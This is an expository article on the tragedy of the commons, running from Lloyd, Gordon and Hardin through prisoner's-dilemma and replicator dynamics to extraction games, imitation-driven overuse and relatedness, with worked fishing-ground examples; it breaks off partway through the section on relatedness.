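# The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary game theory

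## The problem of the commons and the ideas needed to analyse it

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by users who each keep what they take while the loss falls on all of them. The usual illustration is a pasture shared by several herders. A herder who adds an animal gets all of its milk and meat, but its grazing leaves less grass for every herd, so he bears only part of the loss.

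Suppose nine herders share the pasture. An extra animal is worth 10 to its owner, but the grass it eats reduces the payoff of each of the nine by 2, or 18 in total. Adding the animal therefore leaves its owner 8 better off but the group as a whole 8 worse off. The owner gains 8 by adding it whatever the others do, so all nine add one. Each herder has made the choice that is best for himself, but he gains 10 from his own animal, loses 2 to each of the nine, and ends up 8 worse off than if no one had added any.

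The idea is much older than its name. William Forster Lloyd, an economist at Oxford, lectured on it in 1832. *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (Lloyd, 1833) compares a man's own field with a common. In a field that is already full, extra cattle bring their owner nothing, because they eat what his other cattle would have eaten. On a common, they eat mostly what other people's cattle would have eaten. Lloyd concluded that a common also has a "point of saturation", past which nobody gains by adding more cattle, but that it is more heavily stocked at that point than an enclosed field.

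More than a century later, the economist H. Scott Gordon applied the problem to sea fishing. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Rent is the value of the harvest minus the cost of the effort spent on it, and as long as any remains, it draws in more boats.

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In his example of a shared pasture, each herder has reason to enlarge his herd without limit in a world that is limited, and Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." His main subject was human population. He argued that parents add children as herders add cattle, and he wanted to end the freedom to have as many as one liked. That part of the essay has drawn heavy criticism, but the pasture is still used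 as a model of fisheries, forests and much else.

Hardin proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon" as the remedy. His example was bank robbery, which society discourages with penalties rather than by relying on the robber's sense of responsibility. In the pasture example, a charge of more than 8 for each extra animal would leave no herder with a reason to add one, and all nine would be better off for having agreed to it. Hardin also had an evolutionary reason to distrust appeals to conscience. They restrain only people who have a conscience, who then lose ground to those who ignore the appeals.

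Li, Liu and Tu (2026) point out in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* that Hardin's essay contains no formal proof. Karpoff (2021) goes further and calls it "conceptually flawed" because Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity and therefore proposed coercion, although economists including Gordon had already treated the problem as one of property rights. That criticism does not affect the herders' arithmetic, which depends only on who gains and who bears the loss. The step from there to ruin is weaker, because it holds only if the figures of 10 and 2 stay the same as the herds grow. On a real pasture they change, since each extra animal finds less grass than the one before and is worth less to its owner. Once an extra animal is worth no more to him than his own share of the damage, he stops adding animals, as Lloyd had supposed. Whether any grass is left by then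 depends on the pasture as much as on the herders.

### Common-pool resources, open access and public goods

Two properties define a common-pool resource. The first is rivalry, which Li and colleagues call subtractability: what one user takes, the others cannot have. The second is that keeping people out is difficult or very expensive. Fish in the open sea have both properties. A loaf of bread is rival, but the baker can easily withhold it, so it is a private good.

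Open access is different from a common-pool resource, though writers on the commons have often confused the two. Open access means that no rules restrict who may use a resource or how much they may take. A village pasture where only villagers may graze cows, and each household only a limited number, is still a common-pool resource, because the cows compete for grass and strangers' cows are hard to keep off. It is not open access, and many real commons had rules of this kind. Hardin later said that his essay's title should have referred to the unmanaged commons. In a middle case, a fixed group shares the resource but no rule limits what each member takes. The nine herders are in this position, and they overgraze even though no newcomers can join them.

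A public good is a benefit that people must contribute to and that is hard to deny to those who do not. The light from a lighthouse is the textbook example. The selfish act is to withhold a contribution, whereas on a commons it is to take too much. Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, accept that the prisoner's dilemma can represent both conflicts but warn that it gives a false impression of symmetry. Economists distinguish the two by rivalry. A boat that fishes without restraint leaves fewer fish for others, whereas a ship that steers by the lighthouse without paying leaves as much light for the next ship. In biology, according to Dionisio and Gordo, the difference lies in how much competition within the group affects an individual's reproductive success.

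Biologists often use the word "tragedy" both for the overuse of a shared resource and for the failure to produce a shared good. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, apply it to viruses that destroy the bacteria they live on, which is close to Hardin's pasture, and to yeast cells that benefit from an enzyme other cells make. They also apply it to trees that compete for sunlight by growing tall, which fits neither description well. The light is never used up, but every tree puts into its trunk resources it could have put into seeds. Rankin and colleagues liken this to an audience in which the front rows stand up, until everyone is standing and nobody sees any better. The wide usage helps biologists spot a common logic, but it is a poor guide to remedies, because a rule that limits taking does nothing for a good that nobody is producing.

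### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

The smallest game that reproduces the herders' trap has two players and two options. A cooperator is a user who restrains extraction, and a defector is one who does not. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, use the standard payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
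|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff for defecting | 5 | 1 |

A player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. A player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from a payoff of 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Two defecting players would both gain if they could switch to cooperation together and hold each other to it, so a Nash equilibrium is not necessarily good or unavoidable.

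The game is a dilemma because of the order of its four payoffs, 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. Li and colleagues note that theorists usually also require two cooperators to earn more in total than a cooperator and a defector, as they do here (6 against 5). Without this condition, a pair of players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

### Strategies that spread without reasoning

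The analysis so far assumes that players weigh their options. Bacteria and trees do not, and people often do it badly. Evolutionary game theory drops this assumption. Each individual has a strategy, and the aim is to find which strategies become more common over time.

A strategy with a higher payoff can spread through reproduction or copying. If payoffs stand for surviving offspring and offspring inherit their parent's strategy, the strategy with the higher payoff makes up a larger part of the next generation. With copying, each herder occasionally compares his earnings with those of another herder picked at random, and the more the other earns, the more likely he is to adopt the other's way of grazing. Neither process requires herders to work out the consequences for the pasture or even know what game they are in. Frank (2010), in *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, describes the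 resulting conflict without mentioning choice. An individual gains by outcompeting its neighbours, but its share of the group's success is worth less when the group as a whole produces less. Unless something checks selfishness, it usually reduces the group's success.

The counterpart of Nash equilibrium in this setting is the evolutionarily stable strategy, a term that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. When nearly everyone uses such a strategy, no rare alternative can outperform it. With the payoffs above and players who meet at random, cooperators average 2.97 and defectors 4.96 in a population of 99% cooperators and 1% defectors. Defection therefore spreads, so cooperation is not evolutionarily stable. If the proportions are reversed, cooperators average 0.03 and defectors 1.04, so the cooperators die out and defection is evolutionarily stable.

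Every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium when all players use it, but the converse can fail when there are ties. If a new strategy does exactly as well against the established one as the established one does against itself, nobody has a reason to switch, so Nash's condition holds, but the new strategy may still spread. In that case, evolutionary stability requires the established strategy to do better against the new one than the new one does against itself. Such ties matter when users can punish one another, because in a population without defectors, a user who shows restraint but would never give up any payoff to punish others earns just as much as one who would.

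The replicator equation describes how a population's mix of strategies changes over time, whereas stability concerns only the end points. Under this equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population's average. Let x be the share of cooperators and 1 − x the share of defectors, and let players meet at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and gets 3, and otherwise gets nothing, so its average payoff is 3x. A defector averages 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore always earn 1 + x more than cooperators on average.

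With two strategies, the distance between the cooperators' payoff and the population's average is (1 − x) times the gap between the two strategies. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (1 − x) × (3x − 1 − 4x) = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

Copying leads to the same formula, apart from the speed. Herders who restrain themselves and herders who don't compare payoffs at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and they switch towards the behaviour with the higher payoff in proportion to the gap. Change is therefore slow when x is near 0 or 1, because almost everyone already does the same thing and there are few herders of the other kind to copy.

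The expression is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point until none are left. A few values show what happens on the way:

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 | −0.171 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | −0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 | −0.099 |

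The fourth column shows the tragedy: defection, the more successful strategy, keeps spreading, and as it does the population's average payoff falls from near 3 towards 1. A population made up entirely of cooperators stays that way because it has no defectors to multiply, but this equilibrium is unstable, and a single defector is enough to start the decline.

Defectors take over because of the payoffs and the assumption that players meet at random in a very large population. When Weitz and colleagues exchange the rows of the payoff table, cooperation earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defection earns 3 and 0. The rate of change becomes positive, x(1 − x)(1 + x), and cooperators take over. In other games, such as the snowdrift game, each strategy does better when it is rare, and the population settles on a mixture. Even with the original payoffs, cooperators who met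 mostly one another would earn more than the 3x they average when players meet at random.

### Component and collapsing tragedies

After the fall from 3 to 1, the population in the example still exists and still earns something. Rankin and colleagues call this a component tragedy, in which selfish competition lowers the group's average return but stops before the resource is gone. In a collapsing tragedy, competition continues until the resource is gone, and users who cannot live without it die out too. They use the term "resolved conflict" for cases where conflicting interests cost the group nothing.

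The same behaviour can lead to either kind of tragedy. In the Cape honey bee, workers may stop helping the colony and lay their own eggs, and the colony dies when too few are left to work. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, more of the brood develop into queens than is best for the colony, but far from all of them do, and the colony survives but does less well. Rankin and colleagues therefore treat the two kinds of tragedy as parts of one scale. They endorse measuring a group's position on it by comparing the group with one whose members all have the same interests and behave as suits the group best. Measuring how far the group is from complete collapse can also be useful.

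Tragedies of the commons are harder to count than to define, because a collapsed resource is difficult to study and a population that destroyed itself can no longer be sampled. Rankin and colleagues expect component tragedies to be very common, and they probably are, but a survey of living populations would give that impression even if collapses had been frequent in the past.

Lloyd, Gordon and Hardin all expected overuse, but their predictions also fall at different points on the scale. Lloyd's herds stop growing at some size above the best one. Gordon's fishing boats carry on until there is no profit left, which is still a component tragedy because the fish survive. Hardin's herders destroy the pasture. Theory and evidence therefore need to establish when competition leads to some overuse, zero profit or destruction.

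The prisoner's dilemma cannot explain where extraction stops. Its players can only restrain themselves or not, its payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 fix in advance how much harm defection does, and it contains no pasture that could run out. To explain where extraction stops, a theory has to let users choose how much effort to put in, and the return on that effort has to fall as total effort rises.

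## The one-shot extraction game

The standard model with both features has a fixed number of users, n, who each decide once how much effort to spend, without knowing what the others will choose. Effort can mean hours of work, boats or cattle. User i spends xᵢ, and the total is X. *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use* (Sethi and Somanathan, 1996) adapts the game from earlier work by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal and explains it with fishing.

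The resource stock, here the number of fish in the water, stays the same throughout. More effort brings a larger total catch, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Users share the catch in proportion to their effort, so someone who does a tenth of the fishing gets a tenth of the fish. The catch per unit of effort is then the same for everybody. Economists call it the average product, A(X), and it falls as X rises. A unit of effort costs w, which is either a wage or what the user could have earned elsewhere. If a unit of catch sells for 1, user i's payoff is

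xᵢ × (A(X) − w).

The other users' choices affect this payoff only through X. A fisher's payoff is the same whether two large boats or twenty small ones are working the same ground, as long as their total effort is the same.

In the theory's running example, nine fishers share a ground on which A(X) − w = 100 − X. When total effort X is near zero, a unit of effort earns almost 100 after costs. Each additional unit lowers the net return on every unit by 1.

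### The efficient, Nash and zero-profit levels

The users' joint rent is X(100 − X). It is greatest at X = 50, where it comes to 2,500. This total is the efficient level. In general, an extra unit of effort earns A(X) − w but lowers the return on the X units already in use, and the efficient level is where the gain and the loss balance:

A(X) − w = −X × A′(X),

where A′(X), a negative number, is the rate at which the average product changes as effort rises. In the example the condition is 100 − X = X.

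Suppose the nine fishers use 50 units in total, so that each uses 5.56 and earns 278. If one of them added a unit, it would earn 49, but the return on each of the 50 units already in use would fall from 50 to 49, a loss of 50 in all. The group would be 1 worse off. But the fisher who adds the unit owns only a ninth of the 50 units, so he bears only 5.56 of the loss. He gains 43, while the other eight lose 44 between them. With n equal users, overuse arises entirely because each user bears only 1/n of the loss.

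Each user goes on adding effort until the net return on a new unit equals the loss on his own units, and ignores the loss on everyone else's:

A(X) − w = −xᵢ × A′(X).

In the example this becomes xᵢ = 100 − X. If nine fishers each exert x units of effort, then x = 100 − 9x, so x = 10. Total effort is 90, the net return is 10 per unit, and each fisher earns 100. This is a Nash equilibrium. A fisher who goes up to 11 units earns 11 × 9 = 99, and one who goes down to 9 units earns 9 × 11 = 99. The joint rent is 900, compared with a maximum of 2,500.

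At X = 100, a unit of effort earns exactly what it costs, so the rent is zero. Nine fishers would not stay at this level. Each would be putting in 11.1 units of effort for no profit, and any one of them could halve that effort, raise the net return to 5.6 per unit, and earn 31.

Nobody receives the missing 1,600. Suppose a unit of effort costs 100, so that A(X) = 200 − X. At the efficient level, the fishers catch fish worth 7,500 with effort that costs 5,000. At the Nash level, the catch is worth 9,900 and the effort costs 9,000, so they spend another 4,000 to land another 2,400 of fish. If effort instead costs 20 a unit and A(X) = 120 − X, every net figure stays the same, but the value of the catch falls from 3,500 to 2,700 as effort rises from 50 to 90. The same net loss can therefore come with a larger or a smaller catch, so an inefficient fishery does not necessarily land too few fish.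 Sethi and Somanathan exclude the second case by assuming that more effort always brings in more fish.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

The game has no other equilibria, such as one in which two fishers do most of the work and the rest stay at home, which would make 90 a weak prediction. Every fisher who goes out must satisfy xᵢ = 100 − X, and X is the same for all of them, so they all choose the same effort. No one stays at home in equilibrium, because a first unit of effort earns something as long as X is below 100.

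Sethi and Somanathan state the general result in their Proposition 1. The game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which all users spend the same effort and total effort is above the efficient level but below the zero-profit level. They credit Dasgupta and Heal with the existence proof and omit the uniqueness proof, which they call a straightforward extension. Alison Watts (1996) treats uniqueness more generally in *On the uniqueness of equilibrium in cournot oligopoly and other games*. She explains that the older general theorems rest on conditions that become harder to meet as the number of players grows, which limits their use for commons with many users.

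*Joint Production Games and Share Functions* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) proves that there is only one equilibrium. The proof takes a total X and finds the share of it that a user would supply if the others supplied the rest. In the example this share is (100 − X)/X, which falls steadily from 1 when X is 50 to 0 when X is 100. In equilibrium the users' shares must add up to 1. Since every share falls as X rises, they can add up to 1 at only one total. With nine users that total is 90, and each user supplies a ninth of it.

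The method also works when users differ, as real fishers do. Suppose one of the nine has costs that are 10 lower per unit, so that this fisher's net return per unit is 110 − X. The shares now add up to 1 at X = 91. The low-cost fisher spends 19 units and earns 361, while the other eight cut back to 9 units and earn 81 each instead of 100. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, when one active user becomes more productive, that user gains, total effort rises, and every other active user loses. If all users improve at once, total effort still rises, but the theory does not determine whether any particular user gains.

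### Group size

At the Nash equilibrium, each of n identical users exerts effort 100/(n + 1), so total effort is 100n/(n + 1).

| Users | Effort per user | Nash level | Rent per user | Joint rent | Share of the greatest possible rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 400 | 1,600 | 64% |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 900 | 36% |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 4% |

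A sole user chooses the efficient level, since nobody else bears part of the loss. Much of the damage comes from the first few additional users. Going from one user to four adds 30 units of effort, while going from nine to 99 adds only 9. Theorists sometimes express the loss as the "price of anarchy", the best possible joint payoff divided by the joint payoff in the worst equilibrium, and Li and colleagues note that in a commons it typically rises as the group grows. Here it is 2.8 for nine users and 25 for 99, and for large groups it is roughly a quarter of the number of users.

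The same formula gives the effect of a newcomer on the others. When a tenth fisher joins the nine, total effort rises to 90.9 and the newcomer earns 83. The original nine lose about 17 each, or 156 in total. Cornes and Hartley prove for users of any kind that extra users never raise the payoffs of those already there, and lower them if the newcomers put in any effort. In this example, the original nine each cut their effort from 10 to 9.1, though in other cases existing users may increase theirs.

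Cornes and Hartley also give an expression that shows why the number of users matters. A user's return from one more unit of effort is a weighted average of the marginal product, which is what the unit adds to the total catch, and the average product. The weight on the marginal product is the user's share of total effort. Someone who does all the fishing therefore considers only the marginal product and stops at the efficient level, while a user with a tiny share considers almost only the average product. With nine users at the Nash level, the marginal product is 80 below cost and the average product is 10 above it. Weighted by one ninth and eight ninths, these differences cancel, so no user gains by changing their effort, even though one more unit would reduce the group's net return by about 80.

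### Free entry

Nothing so far explains why there should be nine fishers. Under open access, the case that interested Gordon, no rule limits their number. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace his argument to a survey of Prince Edward Island's fishing industry that he made for the Canadian government in 1951. In several of the island's fisheries, especially lobster, landings had not risen for years although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen earned little.

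In Gordon's explanation, someone considering fishing looks at the average catch. In the example, when 90 units of effort are already in use, a newcomer sees that a unit earns 10 more than it costs, and joins. The new unit also takes 1 away from each of the 90 others, but the newcomer owns none of them. More people join for the same reason until the average product falls to the cost of effort at X = 100. Copes (1972), in *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation*, states the condition for the marginal operator, the one who only just finds it worth fishing. Any rent this operator earns attracts more labour and capital. A skipper with lower costs can therefore still make money after entry has stopped.

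People still earn an income when rent is zero, because w includes what they could have earned elsewhere. Where other work pays badly, as it may have done on a small island in 1951, people keep entering the fishery until fishing pays no better.

The argument needs hardly any game theory. Diekert (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective*, points out that under true open access each user is so small a part of the whole that his actions have a negligible effect on the others, leaving no strategic interaction to analyse. The extraction game gives the same result in the limit, since its Nash level approaches 100 as n grows, but for a fixed group the level stays below 100.

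According to Parent and colleagues, Gordon's first theoretical article, from 1953, held the fish population constant and explained falling returns to fishing by the general economic law of diminishing returns. By 1954 he attributed the fall to fishing itself, which leaves fewer fish to catch. In the 1954 model, the population is P = a − bL, where a is its size without fishing, L is the catch and b measures how strongly the catch reduces the population. The catch per unit of effort is cP, where c measures how effective the fishing is. If a unit of effort costs q and a unit of fish sells for 1, entry stops when cP = q, which means the population has fallen to q/c.

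Suppose a unit of effort in an unfished sea would catch fish worth four times its cost. Free entry then reduces the population to a quarter of its original size, whereas the efficient level of effort leaves half. Free entry uses three times as much effort as the efficient level but catches only 50% more fish. Entry stops well before the last fish because scarce fish are expensive to catch. In this model, the population would fall to zero only if fishing cost nothing. But the model is static and leaves out how the stock regrows, so it can't show whether a quarter is enough for the fish to survive.

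### Two choices only

Evolutionary models of the commons often cut the choice down to two levels of effort, low and high. Sethi and Somanathan do so, with total effort at the efficient level or above if everyone chooses low, and at the Nash level or below if everyone chooses high. Cooperators choose low and defectors high. Let low be 6 units and high 10. The payoffs of one fisher then depend on how many of the other eight choose high:

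| Others who choose high | Payoff from low effort | Payoff from high effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 420 |
| 4 | 180 | 260 |
| 8 | 84 | 100 |

High effort earns more in every row and for the numbers in between. Each player earns 276 if all nine choose low, but only 100 if all choose high. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with payoffs that now come from a resource.

Let the other eight fishers spend Y in total. A fisher who spends x earns x(100 − Y − x), which rises with x until x = (100 − Y)/2 and then falls. Each of the other eight spends at most 10, so Y is at most 80 and the peak is at x = 10 or higher. A fisher therefore always earns more from the high effort of 10 than from the low effort of 6.

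The limit on high effort is essential because without it, a fisher's best choice could depend on what the others do. If high were 12 units and all eight others chose it, Y would be 96. The ninth fisher would then lose 96 by choosing high but only 12 by choosing low.

The same is true when users may choose any amount. If the other eight keep to their efficient 5.56 units, the best reply is 27.8. If they choose 10 each, the best reply is also 10, and if they choose 100 or more in total, it is zero. Fishers in this model fish more when others hold back, but unlike Hardin's herders, they also cut back in response to overcrowding, which stops the total at 90.

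### What the result depends on

In the model, users overuse the resource, but a fixed group still keeps some rent. This does not support Hardin's "ruin". Dasgupta wrote of Hardin's passage on the herders that it would be hard to find another of its length and fame with "as many errors", and Diekert tests this criticism by trying to write the passage as a game. If every herder keeps one cow, each gets 1. A herder who adds a second gets almost 2, but if all of them add one, the pasture is ruined and everyone gets 0. A herder who expects all the others to add a second cow therefore does better to keep only one, which brings in almost 1. Ruin is not an equilibrium, for the same reason that nine fishers do not stay at the zero-profit level.

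Overuse depends on each user keeping what he takes. Cornes and Hartley also examine a group whose members receive fixed shares of the total output however much they work, and these members put in too little effort. On the fishing ground where a unit of effort costs 100 and the first unit catches fish worth 200, a fisher entitled to a ninth of the catch would get back about 22 from that unit, so nobody would fish.

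The game also excludes binding agreements. The nine could promise one another to keep to 5.56 units each, and all would be better off if the promise held. But a fisher who broke it and went up to 27.8 units would earn 772 instead of 278, the other eight would each drop to 154, and nobody could punish him. Sethi and Somanathan observe that many field studies find less overuse than the model predicts, and think one clear reason is that real users can impose sanctions. Repeating the game a known, finite number of times does not change the outcome if all users care only about their own payoffs and know this of each other, but an open-ended series of rounds can sustain restraint.

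The fixed stock is the most restrictive assumption. As Sethi and Somanathan say, it is reasonable only if the harvest is negligible compared with the rate at which the resource replenishes itself, which is true of few of the fisheries that people worry about. With a fixed stock, two identical users in the one-shot game keep 89% of the greatest possible rent. But Diekert describes a model in which the stock shrinks as the users harvest it and each can always step up the harvest when the other holds back, and in that model two identical users are enough to dissipate all the rent.

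## Why overuse is evolutionarily stable and how far it goes

In the extraction game, nine fishers reach the Nash level because each works out the best reply to the others. Sethi and Somanathan replace this calculation with the replicator equation, under which a way of fishing spreads when it earns more than the average. Their full model includes enforcers, who give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. Without enforcers, two kinds of user remain: cooperators, who each exert a low effort xₗ, and defectors, who each exert a high effort xₕ.

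Each unit of effort earns A(X) − w, so the defector's advantage is

(xₕ − xₗ) × (A(X) − w).

Since xₕ is larger than xₗ, the advantage is positive as long as the ground yields any rent at all. With a low effort of 6 and a high effort of 10, the nine fishers earn the following:

| Defectors among the nine | Total effort | Net return per unit | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Defector's advantage |
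|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 42 | 252 | 420 | 168 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 180 | 300 | 120 |
| 8 | 86 | 14 | 84 | 140 | 56 |

Under the replicator equation, the share of defectors, d, changes at the rate d(1 − d) times their payoff advantage over cooperators. As in the prisoner's dilemma, d rises from every mixed starting point, so the only stable state is the one in which everybody defects. The exact form of the equation hardly matters. Sethi and Somanathan note that their results hold for a broad class of processes in which the strategy with the higher payoff grows faster.

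The defectors' advantage shrinks as they multiply, because they use up the rent it comes from. It stays above zero only because the high effort is capped at the Nash effort of 10. If defectors exert 12 units instead, defection still gives a higher payoff when there are seven of them, but with eight every unit of effort makes a loss. The number of defectors then hovers between seven and eight, with almost no rent left. The amount of rent that survives in a model with two effort levels therefore depends on the high effort the modeller chooses. A model can show how far selection itself takes extraction only if users are free to try any effort.

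### The Nash level or the zero-profit level

At the Nash level, each of the nine fishers exerts 10 units of effort and earns 100. If one of them raises his effort to 11, he earns 99 and each of the others earns 90, so he loses 1 and they lose 10 each. Whether his higher effort spreads depends on whose earnings people compare with his.

Suppose the nine are one of thousands of groups that form at random each season from a large population. Nearly everyone else fishes on another ground and earns 100. The man who earns 99 is below the population average, so his way of fishing dies out. Any other departure from an effort of 10 also fails, because 10 is the best reply to neighbours who each exert 10. Selection therefore stops at the Nash level without anyone having to calculate it.

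Now suppose the nine know of no other fishing ground, and each season they all copy whoever earned most. After the season in which one man earned 99, all nine exert 11 units, total effort is 99, and each earns 11. That is 89 less than the 100 each would earn if all exerted 10 units. If one fisher then tries 11.1 units, he earns 9.99 while the rest earn 9.90, and they copy him in turn. The process stops when each exerts a ninth of 100, about 11.1 units, and the rent is gone.

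The reason is that a fisher who exerts effort x while the others each exert s earns (x − s)(100 − X) more than each of them, where X is total effort. Exerting more than the others therefore gives a fisher an advantage over them when X is below 100, the zero-profit level, and exerting less does so when X is above it. No fisher can gain an advantage by exerting a different effort only when X = 100.

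The economist Mark Schaffer supplied the concept of stability behind this result. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended Maynard Smith's idea from infinite populations to finite ones. A strategy is stable in this sense if a single member who departs from it earns no more than the others do after the departure, whereas Nash's condition compares his payoff with what he would have earned by staying. Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, set out the two definitions side by side, and on the fishing ground they give opposite verdicts:

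| Effort of the other eight | One fisher tries | He earns | He would have earned | The others now earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 99 | 100 | 90 |
| 11.1 | 10 | 11.1 | 0 | 12.3 |

An effort of 10 is a Nash equilibrium because a fisher who raises his effort to 11 earns 99 instead of 100. It is not stable in Schaffer's sense because the other eight then earn only 90 each, less than he does. An effort of 11.1 is stable in Schaffer's sense but is not a Nash equilibrium. A fisher who cuts back to 10 raises his earnings from zero to 11.1, but nobody copies him because the other eight earn 12.3 each.

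Guse and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the two kinds of equilibrium cannot coincide in games where players choose from a continuous range and one player's choice affects the others' payoffs. This includes any commons with a fixed number of users. At the Nash level a user's own payoff is at its peak, so a small increase in effort barely lowers it but lowers the other users' payoffs much more. A fisher who goes from 10 to 10.1 units reduces their own payoff by 0.01 and each other fisher's by 1.

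Schaffer called such behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes stronger as the population gets smaller. The word describes an effect and implies no malice, since the man who tried 11 may only have wanted more fish. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) used this argument to challenge Milton Friedman's conjecture that the firms that survive market competition are those that maximise profit. A firm that gives up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more is less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

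Atzenhoffer (2008), in *Evolutionary Stability in Common Pool Resources*, applied the concept to an extraction game in which the harvest equals total effort raised to a power between 0 and 1. In each period, every user almost always copies the effort that earned the most in the previous period, but occasionally tries one at random. Users need to know only what the others did and earned. If these experiments are rare enough, the group spends nearly all its time at the effort where the average product equals the cost, so profit is zero.

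This outcome doesn't depend on the number of users. When the harvest is the square root of effort, the efficient effort is 25% of the zero-profit level. Two users in a Nash equilibrium exert 56% of that level and nine exert 89%, while imitators exert 100% in either case. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) found a similar pattern in contests for a prize in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*. Stable effort there is n/(n − 1) times Nash effort, which is double for two rivals and 12.5% more for nine. On the fishing ground, the two predictions therefore differ most for small groups. Two fishers keep most of the possible rent in a Nash equilibrium but none of it if they copy each other.

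Atzenhoffer also proves that the zero-profit state withstands any number of deviators. In the nine-user example, if m fishers exert x units while the rest exert 11.1, the m fishers each earn m(x − 11.1)² less profit than each of the others. Two who cut back by the same amount therefore fall twice as far behind as one would, so restraint cannot become established by several users adopting it at once.

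Real users probably compare themselves with some people on their own ground and some elsewhere. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, worked out the cases in between for competing firms, whose payoffs have the same form as the fishers' because the price falls as total output rises. Everyone compares the deviator's payoff with the average of all other members of the population. If N people fish in groups of n, the deviator's own neighbours make up (n − 1)/(N − 1) of the comparison, and only they suffer from what he does. With nine to a ground, the stable effort is 100 divided by 10 minus this weight:

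| Grounds in the population | Weight of neighbours | Effort per user | Total effort on each ground | Rent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.1 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 10.5 | 94.4 | 58 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 10.1 | 90.8 | 93 |
| Very many | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

When users can look at a second ground, this alone restores more than half the rent that nine users keep at the Nash level. The zero-profit result is therefore less robust than the overuse, since use is far above the efficient level of 50 in every row of the table.

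Suppose each fisher pays 50 a season for a mooring, which leaves him 50 at the Nash level. Because everyone pays the same, the mooring does not change who earns most, and copying within one ground would still push effort up to 11.1 units each, where all nine lose 50. Ireland doubts that people adopt a strategy that has ruined its user, and adds the condition that a deviator must at least break even before others follow. Effort then stops at 10.6 units each, where the rent just covers the mooring.

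A more basic doubt is that imitators in Atzenhoffer's model compare users within a season but never compare one season with the next. Real fishers who had all earned 100 last year would notice that this year's best earner made only 99, and might well not copy him. Guse and colleagues cite Bergin and Bernhardt, who found that learners who judge their own alternatives settle on the Nash equilibrium, while those who imitate others settle on the equilibrium that follows from relative payoffs. Atzenhoffer suggests that imitation could explain the rapid deforestation of South America, but offers no evidence that people clearing forest there copy one another. Until someone shows how a given group of users learns, theory can only place its effort somewhere between the Nash level and the zero-profit level.

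### Relatedness and restraint

Frank put the conflict between outcompeting one's neighbours and weakening one's group into a single formula, which suits parasites in a host or cells in a colony. Let x be an individual's competitiveness, on a scale from 0 for complete restraint to 1, and let x̄ be the average in its group. Its fitness is

w = (x/x̄) × (1 − x̄).

The fraction x/x̄ is the individual's share of the group's output, relative to an equal share. The group's output is 1 − x̄, which falls to zero when everyone competes as hard as possible. Multiplying out gives w = x × (1/x̄ − 1), which is effort times a net return that falls as the group's average effort rises, as it does on the fishing ground. The zero-profit level here is x̄ = 1.

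The formula also includes relatedness, r, which measures how alike the members of a group are. It is the amount by which the group's average x rises, on average, when an individual's own x is one unit higher. In a group of clones, the average rises by the full unit, so r is 1. When an individual's x is uncorrelated with the group's average, r is 0.

Now raise x a little. At a given group average, this adds 1/x̄ − 1 to fitness per unit. But it goes along with a rise of r in the group's average, and each unit of that costs x/x̄². At the stable value z, where everyone has x = x̄ = z, the gain and the loss must cancel:

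(1 − z)/z − r/z = 0, so z = 1 − r.

This is a case of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Under this rule, a cooperative act spreads if the fitness it gives others, multiplied by their relatedness to the actor, exceeds the actor's own loss of fitness.

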